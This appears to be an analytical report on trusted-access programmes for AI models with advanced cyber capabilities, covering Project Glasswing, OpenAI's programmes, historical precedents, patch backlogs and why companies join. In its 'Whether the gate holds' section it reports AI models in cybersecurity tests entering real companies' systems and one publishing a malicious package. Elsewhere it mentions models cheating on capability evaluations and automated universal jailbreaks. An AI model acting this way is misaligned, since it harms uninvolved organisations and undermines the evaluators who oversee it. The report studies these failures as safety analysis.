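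Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, a body through which health organisations share security information, took legal action in 2023 to disrupt the use of unauthorised copies of Cobalt Strike. About two years later, Fortra reported that the number of unauthorised copies seen in use had fallen by 80% and that the partners had seized more than 200 internet domains. The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says* reports that the average time from detecting a copy to taking it down had fallen below a week in the United States and below two weeks worldwide. These are good results, but they cover only copies that the partners could see. ITPro quotes Fortra's Bob Erdman as confirming that attackers had changed their methods, as the company had expected. He had named a move to less popular tools as one likely change, so some of the attacks have probably continued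 with different software.

Fortra has to send customers a program that works on their own machines, so its weak point was theft rather than the vetting of buyers, and old versions remained useful to criminals for years. An AI model's weights, the numbers fixed during training, stay on servers run by the developer or its cloud partners. Someone who steals a participant's login is still using the developer's service, so the developer can record the requests and end the thief's access by cancelling the login. Fortra and its partners needed two years of legal action and seizures to cut off criminal use, and did so less completely.

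OpenAI has less control over its software once customers install it on their own systems. Its *Service terms*, as updated on 13 November 2026, require these customers to permanently delete every copy when the agreement ends. Honest customers will comply, but the requirement does not bind someone who steals a copy.

A developer can close a participant's account to end their access to the model, but the participant keeps what the model has already produced. A working exploit obtained the day before can still be copied as easily as a cracked version of Cobalt Strike, although it is useful for a shorter time because it attacks one flaw and fails wherever someone has installed the patch.

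The developer must also notice that something is wrong. A thief who takes over a penetration tester's account can ask for much the same things as the tester, so the requests may not look unusual. Anthropic requires participants to replace API keys every seven days, which limits the damage even if nobody notices the theft.

The comparison with Cobalt Strike would become almost exact if someone stole the weights or another developer published an equally capable model for anyone to download. Users could then run the model where no developer could monitor it, and nobody could withdraw it.

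### Microsoft's early warnings

The Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) distributes knowledge instead of a tool. Shortly before Microsoft releases a patch, it gives security companies details of the flaw so that their products can recognise attacks as soon as possible. But a description that helps someone detect an attack often also helps them carry one out.

Information shared through MAPP has leaked before. In 2012 Microsoft expelled a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPTech, for breaking its confidentiality agreement after attack code for a Windows flaw appeared online. Another suspected leak, in 2025, involved SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. According to Red Hot Cyber (2025), Microsoft notified MAPP members about serious SharePoint flaws on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, and the first attacks came on 7 July. Dustin Childs of Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, which buys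 and reports flaws, thought a member had probably used the information to build exploits quickly. Hackers whom Microsoft linked to the Chinese state later broke into the systems of hundreds of companies and government agencies.

The timing is suggestive, but it doesn't prove that a member leaked information. ProPublica found that a team of engineers in China had maintained SharePoint for years, including the version that the hackers attacked. Information could also have leaked from there, though ProPublica's finding doesn't show that it did. Microsoft investigated a possible leak and then limited access for members in countries where companies must report vulnerabilities to their governments, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025). Those members now get a general written description without the sample exploit code, according to Paganini's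 *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China* (2025).

The episode suggests that, in AI programmes, vetting a company isn't enough if the law can compel it to hand over what it learns. Even an honest participant may have to tell its government about every zero-day the model finds. MAPP also shows how hard it is to trace a leak among many recipients of the same message. An AI developer is better off because its logs can show which accounts asked about a flaw and when, whereas Microsoft could not see what members did with a notice after opening it. But the logs can't trace a finding once a participant has put it in an email, so findings remain as exposed as MAPP's notices.

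Microsoft's remedy of withholding sample code may also be losing its value, because it protects users only as long as turning a description into an exploit is slow or difficult. OpenAI's models have already written the React Server Components exploit for vetted users, from a request that cites only a public blog post and an entry in the public catalogue of known flaws. Anyone with a careful written warning and a permissive model can do the same.

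### Embargoes

Many flaws affect more than one supplier. A mistake in the Linux kernel, for example, affects every company that distributes its own version of Linux, and if one publishes a fix early, it exposes the others' customers. The people who know about such a flaw therefore often agree on an embargo, a promise to say nothing until a set date. Linux distributors coordinate through a private mailing list, linux-distros, whose managers admit members based on their track record and have traditionally limited embargoes to 14 days.

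The best-known embargo to fail covered Meltdown and Spectre, processor flaws that let one program read another's memory. Google researchers told Intel and other chip makers about the flaws in June 2017, and the companies planned to publish on 9 January 2018. Linux's developers work in public, so anyone could read the large and oddly hurried repair they had to make. Outsiders began to work out what it was for, the press picked up the story, and the companies published six days early, on 3 January. No one had to break the embargo for this to happen. Intel later told members of Congress that it had not informed the US government's computer emergency team before the news became public.

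AI increases the number of secrets maintainers must keep at once. International Business Times Australia reports that OpenAI disclosed 304 critical findings from GPT-6 Cyber to maintainers, along with proposed patches. When an open-source project accepts such a patch, the fix is visible before most users have installed it. An attacker outside the programme can compare the old code with the new, find the flaw and write an exploit, perhaps with the help of an ordinary model. The Meltdown leak was of this kind, and vetting participants does not prevent such leaks.

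Project Glasswing's early rules kept findings within the programme. In May 2026 Anthropic changed them to let partners share findings with regulators, industry bodies and the public under the usual norms of responsible disclosure (Quartz, 2026). The change was sensible because a closed group of some 50 organisations would otherwise have kept what it knew about everybody's software to itself, repeating the worst feature of the Meltdown embargo on a larger scale.

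An embargo covers one flaw and ends on an agreed date, after which everyone has the same information. A trusted-access programme restricts a general ability, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has set a date on which everyone will get it. A small Linux distributor left off the mailing list waits two weeks at most, but a security firm that Anthropic rejects may still be outside the programme a year later.

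### Export rules on intrusion software

Governments have also tried to control who gets attack tools. Some 40 states coordinate their export controls on weapons and dual-use goods through the Wassenaar Arrangement, though each state writes and enforces its own rules. In December 2013 the members added controls connected with "intrusion software", programs that evade a computer's defences to extract data or take control. The controls apply mainly to the systems that create, deliver and command such programs. Members were worried about companies selling surveillance tools to repressive governments.

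The case of the Italian company Hacking Team shows how a licensing system can fail. The company sold spyware to police forces and intelligence services, and in 2015 Italy gave it a broad export licence. That July, intruders published its internal files, which showed that its past customers included Sudan's security service. Italy withdrew the broad licence in 2016. Officials had been approving sales without seeing how buyers used the product, and the identities of some buyers became known only through the break-in.

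The controls also affected people they weren't meant for. When the US Commerce Department proposed its version in 2015, security researchers objected that they might need a licence to send an exploit to a colleague abroad or to report a flaw to a foreign manufacturer. The United States dropped the draft and went back to the other members, who agreed in 2017 to exempt vulnerability disclosure and responses to cyber incidents. The Commerce Department published its revised rule in October 2021, almost eight years after the original agreement.

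AI developers have already had the same problem with definitions. A rule that forbids certain techniques also covers defenders who use them, so OpenAI's August addendum needed an exception for authorised testing, much as Wassenaar needed one for disclosure. Developers can correct such mistakes faster than Wassenaar's members can, because they do not need 40 governments to agree. Anthropic rebuilt its verification programme less than six months after launching it.

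Trusted access differs most from ordinary software distribution in what crosses the border. Export controls were developed for goods and technical information that a seller sends abroad, and they generally exempt published software, which is why anyone can download Metasploit. A hosted model stays in place while a user in another country sends a request and gets back text, so regulators have to decide whether the export is the model, access to it or the exploit in the reply. Despite this uncertainty, the US government used export controls against Anthropic's most advanced models in June 2026.

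The developer of a hosted model can also see how approved customers use it, which is information that Italy's officials never had. Participants are therefore supervised more closely, and they also have weaker rights. An American exporter that is refused a licence can appeal within the Commerce Department under published rules, but a company that OpenAI turns down for Daybreak Red can only ask OpenAI again.

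## The argument for giving defenders access first

OpenAI and Anthropic justify turning some defenders away by arguing that trusted organisations can repair their software if they get a dangerous capability before attackers do. Those repairs make everyone who runs the software safer, including people neither company would admit. When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026, it predicted that it would "not be long before such capabilities proliferate". In August, OpenAI wrote that defenders had "a narrowing window to prepare".

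This defenders-first argument has four premises:

1. The restricted models give an attacker real power that other tools don't.
2. Defenders get that power well before rival developers or open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) catch up.
3. Participants turn early access into fixes that reach the machines people use.
4. The gate holds, so the capability stays with defenders and does no harm in their hands.

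The argument for giving defenders access first depends on four conditions. The models must add substantial capability, or restricting them only inconveniences honest testers. Defenders must get access before attackers have similar capabilities, and they must use that time to fix vulnerabilities, or the head start is wasted. Access controls must also keep attackers out, or the programme itself will give them these capabilities.

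### The power the models add

The best independent evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested the cyber skills of AI models since 2023. Its narrow tasks each test one skill, such as finding a flaw in a web application or working out what a compiled program does. In its cyber ranges, a model must plan and carry out a whole attack on a simulated network. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it.

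In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* called the model "a step up over previous frontier models". Most of the improvement was on cyber ranges. On narrow tasks of "apprentice" difficulty, Mythos Preview completed more than 85%, about the same as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, according to UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It’s Hyped Up to Be?* A month later, AISI tested a newer version, which finished the range The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10, according to Shah (2026) in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. No model had completed Cooling Tower before. The improvement seems to come less from any one skill than from completing dozens of steps in sequence without help, which is the part of an attack that amateurs find hardest.

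AISI also estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a human expert. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then "substantially exceeded" even the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. AISI was unsure whether this was "an isolated break" or the start of a faster trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, which also reports that the newest models are beginning to outgrow AISI's tests.

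But the ranges are easier than real networks. They have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, so a model can succeed with behaviour that would get a real intruder caught. AISI also reported in July that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which makes the scores harder to interpret. In OpenAI's challenges, even GPT-6 Cyber failed against the fully hardened targets. The evidence that models make attackers more capable is therefore stronger for attacks on a small hospital with nobody watching its alerts at night than for attacks on a large bank.

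The security specialist Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, rejects the common belief that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities as "just not true". He cites no measurements, but Anthropic partly agreed in May, writing that many generally available models could already find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones, and that they were worse at exploiting them. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Some of that difference may come from extra effort. The far wider gap between the two models in Anthropic's exploit test on patched Firefox flaws is harder to dismiss. Schneier's doubt is therefore better supported for finding flaws than for exploiting them, and exploitation is the better reason to restrict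 a model.

### The length of the lead

Anthropic's lead over its closest competitor lasted a few weeks at most. In April, AISI saw both Anthropic's model and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 make some of the largest jumps in cyber skill since its testing began. On 2 June 2026, Anthropic predicted that many other AI companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months. Defenders mainly need a lead over the first equally capable model without safeguards, so GPT-5.5's arrival matters less because OpenAI also put filters and vetting around it.

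The model that eventually gives attackers similar capabilities will probably be open-weight, so its developer will be unable to monitor its use or withdraw it. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese open-weight models with closed models released earlier. Each model got five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on these tasks as the best closed models released four months earlier. On the cyber ranges, which are simulated networks, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months earlier on the narrow tasks but fell further behind on The Last Ones, one of the ranges.

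AISI put the gap between open-weight and closed models at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. If the same gap applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight model would reach its April level between August and November 2026, but AISI warns against reading its result that way. The open models had caught up with closed models from before the April jump, and their progress doesn't predict whether they will reproduce the jump. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, also assessed Kimi K3, whose developer planned to publish its weights at the end of July, and found that it trailed the leading closed US models. The lead in Mythos-level skills may be longer than seven months, but it is still a lead of months, and the measured gap has been shrinking.

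When the lead ends, price is unlikely to hold attackers back, because an attacker with an open model could afford many failed attempts. AISI estimated that one long attempt at a cyber range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Trained refusals barely slowed AISI's testers.

Developers also shorten defenders' lead by releasing capable models to the public. Nine weeks after launching Glasswing, Anthropic released Fable 5, a Mythos-class model, and only safeguards keep the public from using its cyber skills. In February 2026, AISI's researchers described an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks (ways past a model's safeguards that work on almost any request) even against the best-defended systems. This doesn't show that Fable 5's safeguards have failed, but defenders lose their lead over the public whenever a public model's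 safeguards fail.

Most defenders also started late. Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools, but by June it had admitted only about 200 organisations to Glasswing. A regional hospital that Anthropic admitted in October began six months after the first partners, a delay equal to most of the lead AISI measured.

Each new restricted model gives defenders a new lead over attackers. GPT-6 Cyber found Firefox flaws that earlier AI testing had missed, and open-weight models won't be able to find them for some time. Defenders therefore face a series of deadlines, roughly half a year apart if AISI's estimate holds, and must fix the flaws each model finds before attackers can find them too.

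### From a finding to an installed fix

Anthropic reported that Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by late May. Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects with Mythos Preview, finding 23,019 candidate flaws. The model itself rated 6,202 of these high or critical.

Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, then examined 1,752 of the 6,202 candidates that the model had rated high or critical. They confirmed 1,587 (90.6%) as real flaws, but only 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical. At that rate, nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 would be high or critical.

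Finding a candidate vulnerability protects nobody until four more steps are complete. First, a researcher validates it by reproducing the flaw, judging its severity, checking whether a fix already exists and writing a report. Second, the maintainer receives the report in private. By convention, the details become public 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if the patch comes sooner. Third, the maintainer writes a patch that closes the hole without breaking anything else, then tests and releases it. Finally, everyone who runs the software has to install the patch.

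The figures for the open-source scan show where the backlog forms. Coopersmith (2026) copied the May counts of reports and patches to a security mailing list in a post titled *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Anthropic (2026) published the November figures on the dashboard.

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates from the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
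| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,752 (high or critical only) | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 (high or critical only) | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | Not given | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Installed by users | No count | No count |

The longest queue is for human review. By November the outside firms had examined 6,376 candidates, and Anthropic had sent another 3,225 straight to maintainers. Roughly three-quarters of the candidates had been neither examined by the firms nor sent directly to maintainers. Confirmed flaws may also wait, because Anthropic hasn't had the capacity to report them all.

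Maintainers, many of whom are volunteers, also have a backlog. Some asked Anthropic in the spring to send reports more slowly because they needed time to design patches. Anthropic said a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, but that average presumably covers only flaws that already had a patch. By November, maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them, up from 6% in May.

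The last step, installing the fix, is the hardest to see from outside. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, encryption software used by billions of devices, that would have let an attacker forge the certificate a website uses to prove its identity. A fake bank site could then have looked genuine. The maintainers fixed the flaw, but a router or payment terminal that contains wolfSSL stays exposed until its manufacturer includes the fix in an update and the owner installs it. Nobody in the programme counts those installations. In CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing*, the Cloud Security Alliance, the SANS Institute and OWASP, all security bodies, warn that organisations are "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term by attackers who use AI to find and exploit flaws faster than defenders can patch them.

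### VulnCheck's count

VulnCheck, a company that tracks which flaws attackers exploit, regards the programme's public record as a failure. Its researcher Patrick Garrity analysed Anthropic's ledger, which lists findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. Most entries omit the details of the flaw until the disclosure period ends. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), the ledger had 7,349 entries on 2 November. Garrity excluded 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn entries, leaving 5,276. Anthropic had marked 217 of those as fixed, had reported another 4,866 to maintainers, and had yet to report the other 193.

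The trend troubled Garrity more than the total. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) counted 202 fixes in early September. Two months later, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found only 15 more, while Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 candidates over the same period.

The ledger and the dashboard list nearly the same number of flaws reported by Anthropic (5,083 and 5,087) but very different numbers fixed by maintainers (217 and 629). The lower figure is best treated as a minimum, since 412 patches on the dashboard have no matching "fixed" entry in the ledger. Anthropic also warned in May that it was probably undercounting fixes, because some maintainers release them without an announcement. Even the higher figure leaves about seven of every eight reported flaws without a known patch.

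One of VulnCheck's criticisms rests on a misreading. Garrity took the rise in duplicates, from two to more than 1,600 between September and November, to mean that other people were finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic's reports were waiting in the queue. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that is the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings, and it lists flaws that outsiders already knew about as "withdrawn". The rise shows that Anthropic had been counting some of its own discoveries twice. Anthropic lowered three of its published totals in November for this reason and because it had withdrawn some findings.

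Garrity's doubts about quality are better founded. Anthropic's dashboard gives a true-positive rate of 94.2%, but this is the share that the outside firms judged to be real, and it includes flaws that were already known or that a maintainer won't bother to fix. Reports that skip the firms can be much worse. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the first 34 he assessed, 19 weren't vulnerabilities, six were of low severity and nine were still undecided. VulnCheck links these reports to OSS Scanner, a service that Anthropic launched on 8 October, which lets maintainers request a scan and sort the results themselves. Anthropic says it is "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings", and the new service eases that partly by giving maintainers more of the work.

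### Who owns the code

The public record leaves out a large part of the programme. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis of the same figures, points out that only the open-source work can be measured from outside. If Microsoft or Cisco finds a flaw in its own product and quietly patches it, nothing appears in that record.

Those companies are likely to repair flaws faster, because a company that scans its own code doesn't need to persuade a stranger that a flaw is real, and it employs the people who write the patch. Mozilla fixed its 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox. Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products, put more than five times as many patches as usual into one release. Cloudflare, which handles part of the internet's traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity, but Anthropic didn't say how many Cloudflare had fixed.

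The fastest repairs that Anthropic reported in May were made with a public model, Opus 4.7, rather than a restricted one. Customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's product for scanning a company's own code, used the model to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributed the speed largely to the companies fixing their own code. That explanation is persuasive, and it slightly weakens the argument for giving defenders access first, because owning the code seems to affect the speed of repair more than access to the strongest model does.

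By October the partners' total had grown to at least 129,000 verified flaws for the period from April to July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Anthropic expected the true impact to be at least five times higher because the survey had reached a limited number of partners. That estimate assumes that the partners who answered are typical, but those with the most to report may have been the keenest to reply. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* adds that fewer than half of the partners surveyed disclosed how many flaws they had patched, so most of the patch count, which would be the best evidence for the programme, is missing.

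Anthropic launched Glasswing with up to $100 million in credits for using its model and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. In August, it announced a further $35 million in credits for groups that patch open-source software or automate patching. The credits pay for use of the model, but the shortage is of people who know a project well enough to judge whether a proposed patch is safe.

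### The flaws that attackers use

The queue of unpatched flaws matters partly because attackers exploit some of them. The French technology site Clubic reported in November 2026 that VulnCheck had counted more than 100,000 flaws recorded that year, over twice the total for 2025. The share that attackers exploited had stayed near 1.4%.

The share of flaws that are exploited has held steady, but the total number of flaws has doubled. If VulnCheck calculates the share in the same way each year, 1.4% of 100,000 is about 1,400 exploited flaws, against fewer than 700 the year before. Security teams have to deal with about twice as many exploited flaws and pick them out of a list that is also twice as long.

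So far, attackers have not exploited flaws found by AI at a higher rate than other flaws. Todd cites VulnCheck's finding for the first half of 2026 that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 AI-discovered flaws, or 1.3%. By November, attackers had exploited two of the 442 catalogued flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic. At the general rate, they would have exploited about six, but the difference may be partly due to chance because the counts are small.

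Defenders of the programme could say that these flaws went unused because maintainers patched them before anyone published the details, which is what coordinated disclosure is for. Sceptics could say that attackers never wanted them. Aviv Nahum of the security company Above Security told Todd that attackers choose flaws for their "reachability, economics, access, and operational value". Both explanations fit a low rate, so the rate can't show whether Glasswing prevented any attacks. It also leaves out the case that matters most to the defenders-first argument, in which an attacker finds a zero-day with AI and uses it undetected.

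Sorting the queue by exposure would probably help more than sorting it by the model's severity ratings, which people downgraded in about a third of the serious cases they confirmed. Diana Kelley of Noma Security told Todd that a flaw on an exposed, critical system is very different from the same flaw behind effective isolation.

### Whether the gate holds

Access restrictions can fail in several ways: someone gets past the vetting, someone steals from the developer, or the model attacks a system its user never meant to touch. All three, or something close to them, occurred in 2026.

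By late November, a technical fault had caused some individuals to lose their Blue access, which was a partial failure of OpenAI's vetting. The harm was probably limited, since Blue allows little of the most dangerous work.

The security of the developers' own networks came into question in October. Researchers at the security startup Cathedral said their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through another company's software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. eSecurity Planet reported that month that Anthropic had confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details. Anthropic said that no model weights, source code or conversations were exposed, that Cathedral had overstated the risk, and that the researchers had broken its bug bounty rules. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards.

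If Anthropic's account is right, the most important barrier held, since a thief without the weights can't run the model elsewhere. The intrusion is still a bad sign, because a company that asks participants for background checks and weekly key changes was itself exposed through a supplier. Developers also hold vulnerability reports that attackers would want. Anthropic's backlog contains thousands of confirmed or suspected unpatched flaws in widely used software, and a thief who stole those reports wouldn't need the model. The backlog therefore makes access controls more important, and each month of delay in patching adds to what a break-in could yield.

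In the third kind of failure, which involved no dishonest person, models from several developers entered real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests in 2026. The Hugging Face break-in in July was one such case, although OpenAI says GPT-5.6-Cyber was not involved. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents involving Claude models. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), it explained that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Mythos 5 put a malicious package into a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide what they had done. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real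 companies' systems during tests, according to CNN in August and The Indian Express in September.

Government testers at AISI had the same trouble, disclosing that agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". In October, AISI published an inquiry into why Mythos 5 had attempted an attack on a software supply chain, the outside code that programs depend on. In AISI's separate simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks of this kind more often than earlier OpenAI models did. AISI has since changed the security of its test environments and says more work is needed.

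The people running the tests in these incidents were among the best qualified in the world, which makes the incidents more troubling than if vetting had let the wrong people in. A participant in Red Team Access or Daybreak Red runs similar models with loosened safeguards, often with less experience of what the models do when they get stuck. OpenAI advises participants to isolate the model from live systems and the open internet, test the isolation regularly and review what the model does. That is sound advice, but a penetration test of a real network can't be entirely isolated from real systems.

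Running the model inside a product, as Anthropic has done with Mythos 5 in Claude Security since August, should reduce both this risk and the risk from dishonest users. The model has less room to go wrong because its task is limited to scanning the customer's own code and a person must approve every patch it suggests. This arrangement wouldn't suit a red team, whose job is to attack, but far more organisations mainly need to fix vulnerabilities.

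### The weakest premise

The argument depends most on the claim that early access leads to fixes. If the software stayed as it was, a powerful model, a long head start and secure access controls would only postpone the danger. This claim is also the weakest of the four, at least for open-source software, which most commercial products contain.

Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to open-source maintainers by 22 May. More than five months later, maintainers had patched 629 of all the flaws it had ever reported. Even if all 629 were in the May batch, they would make up only about two-fifths of it. The true share could be somewhat higher, because Anthropic misses some unannounced fixes and has since removed duplicates from its count. But AISI estimates the lead over open-weight models at four to seven months, and at this pace a large part of the May batch would still be unpatched when an equally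 capable open-weight model arrived.

The best reply is that releasing Mythos Preview to everyone in April without safeguards would have been worse. Maintainers would have faced the same reports from many more people, and attackers would have been reading the same code at the same time. Patching two-fifths of a batch before attackers catch up is better than patching none of it. This is a fair defence of delaying general release but a weaker one of choosing a small group to go first, since most of the 37,966 candidates came from Anthropic's own scanning and public models could have found some of them.

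Failures of trusted access are serious but, on the evidence so far, limited. A stolen login or a model that takes unsafe actions harms particular victims, and the AI developer can respond by closing the account or repairing the test environment. An unpatched flaw in a common library can do wider harm, because any attacker who finds it can exploit it and the AI developer can't fix it for the maintainer.

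The argument for giving defenders access first is most convincing for companies that own their code and can update users' software without asking them, as browser makers do. Among such companies, early access has produced hundreds of fixes in a single release. For a volunteer project whose software is built into other people's products, a better model adds to the list of problems to fix, and the maintainers need help from people who can check and write patches. Patch counts from programme partners would show how far these benefits extend beyond a few well-publicised companies.

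## Why large companies take part

Companies that can release their own fixes gain the most from early access, and they made up much of Anthropic's first list of partners. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names eleven launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations had access from the start.

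These companies had different reasons to join. Apple writes the software its customers use, while JPMorganChase has to keep a bank running. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell cybersecurity to other companies. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out the cloud services that many customers use to access the model. These roles overlap most at Microsoft, which owns Windows, sells security products, distributes Claude and has its own cyber model.

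### Software owners and the 100-million-person estimate

When Anthropic widened Glasswing in June, it said that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic. It estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

The estimate makes most sense for companies whose code runs on other people's machines. Suppose a flaw in a phone's operating system lets a malicious message take over the phone. The manufacturer corrects the code once, tests it and sends out an update. If 200 million phones install the update, that one repair protects all their users. A hospital that corrects its own firewall settings also does useful work, but it protects only the hospital.

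Anthropic doesn't explain in its announcement how it calculated the figure, which counts people an attack could affect rather than customers. A large power company could therefore qualify because an attack on it would cause a blackout. A very small organisation could also qualify, such as the open-source project that maintains curl, a data-transfer tool that runs in billions of devices.

Software owners also have an interest in joining because they may find flaws in their products before attackers do. If an attacker finds a flaw first, the owner has to write a patch in a hurry while customers are under attack. According to ITPro's *Cybersecurity in the age of Mythos*, companies with private source code can scan it themselves and patch the worst flaws before outsiders learn of them.

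The programme gave Apple permission to use Mythos Preview, which it could not buy elsewhere in April. Money is a minor consideration for companies of this size. Anthropic priced the model at $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). At roughly ten tokens a line, the model could read a ten-million-line program once for about $2,500. A real scan costs far more, because the model rereads the code and writes out long chains of reasoning, but Apple could pay for it many times over, and Anthropic's credits covered much of the early use.

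### Operators of critical systems

JPMorganChase was the only bank among the launch partners. Tech Jack Solutions, which sorts the partners by the part of the software supply chain they cover, lists it as the member with practical knowledge of a regulated industry.

A bank, like Apple, can scan and repair the programs it has written, but it depends on suppliers to fix the databases and operating systems it buys. If the model finds a flaw in bought software, the bank can report it to the supplier, restrict access to the affected machine and monitor it closely until a patch arrives. Operators such as banks therefore benefit mostly from early warning, and other users of the same product benefit only if the bank reports the flaw to the supplier.

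Companies that depend on operational technology, the computers that control pumps, valves and generators, had the strongest complaint about the first selection. Nextgov/FCW's *Operational technology providers are feeling ‘annoyance’ at exclusion from Anthropic’s Mythos rollout* (2026) reported in May that these companies and their suppliers were pressing for access. One person familiar with the discussions said that those who chose the first members "weren't thinking in those terms". Hackers backed by Iran had recently disrupted control systems in several US infrastructure sectors by attacking equipment made by Rockwell Automation.

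The sources were anonymous, and some may have been lobbying for their own admission. But Anthropic conceded the substance of the complaint in June, saying that power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware had not been well represented in the first group, and it added organisations from all five sectors.

Access helps operators of infrastructure such as water plants less than it helps phone makers. These operators usually can't take a plant offline to install a fix, and much of their equipment is old and controlled by its manufacturer. Admitting the manufacturer to a programme may help a water company more than admitting the water company itself.

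### Security vendors

A security vendor can pass the benefit of access on to its customers, much as a software owner can. When CrowdStrike learns to recognise a new kind of attack, it can update the protection on all its customers' machines.

Vendors also had a commercial reason to take part, since early access gives them time to change what they sell. The technology research firm Forrester argues in *Project Glasswing: The 10 Consequences Nobody’s Writing About Yet* that finding flaws no longer sets a security firm apart, and that customers will instead pay for help interpreting, ranking and repairing them. It says firms that still price penetration tests as though discovery were the valuable part will lose revenue.

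Admission is itself a selling point. Mondoo, a smaller company that manages vulnerabilities for its customers, told prospective buyers that its acceptance into Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program was an "independent read" on how it operates. Buyers have reason to discount this. Anthropic's October rules for Defense Access ask for a verified business, a description of its security work and its own statement about its login controls. None of these requirements measures the quality of the firm's product.

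Rapid7, which develops Metasploit, joined Glasswing in the June expansion. *Rapid7 Gains Access To Anthropic’s Project Glasswing To Explore Frontier AI* (Woolwine, 2026) describes the purpose as internal defensive work, so at that point the access gave Rapid7's own teams a tool but did not give the company a new product to sell.

Companies that join become dependent on the developer. Forrester calls Anthropic the most important partner of every security company, at least until another developer has an equally capable model. This dependence puts vendors at risk of losing access, as happened on 12 June, when Anthropic disabled Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all customers after a US government directive. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported frustration across the cyber and technology sectors. A vendor can reduce this risk by using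 two developers. By August, Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks had all joined both OpenAI's partner programme and Glasswing.

### Cloud distributors

From April, participants could use Mythos Preview through Amazon's Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI or Microsoft's Foundry, or directly from Anthropic. A bank that already keeps its code and records with one of these cloud providers can add the model to its existing account and keep its negotiated discount.

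Cloud companies want to offer the model mainly because customers might otherwise move work to a competitor that does. Amazon faces this risk. In early December, most Bedrock customers who wanted the Cyber Verification Program still had to use a separate service, Claude Platform on AWS, or go elsewhere. Google could already offer the program to customers who agreed to share data with Anthropic for each model and location they used.

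The cloud company makes a sale through distribution but does not control admission. Anthropic checks the applicant, and the customer must prove that it administers the cloud account before Anthropic will link the account to the customer.

### How access becomes a product

Most organisations will never apply to a trusted-access programme, but developers can still reach them by letting a vetted vendor use the model on their behalf.

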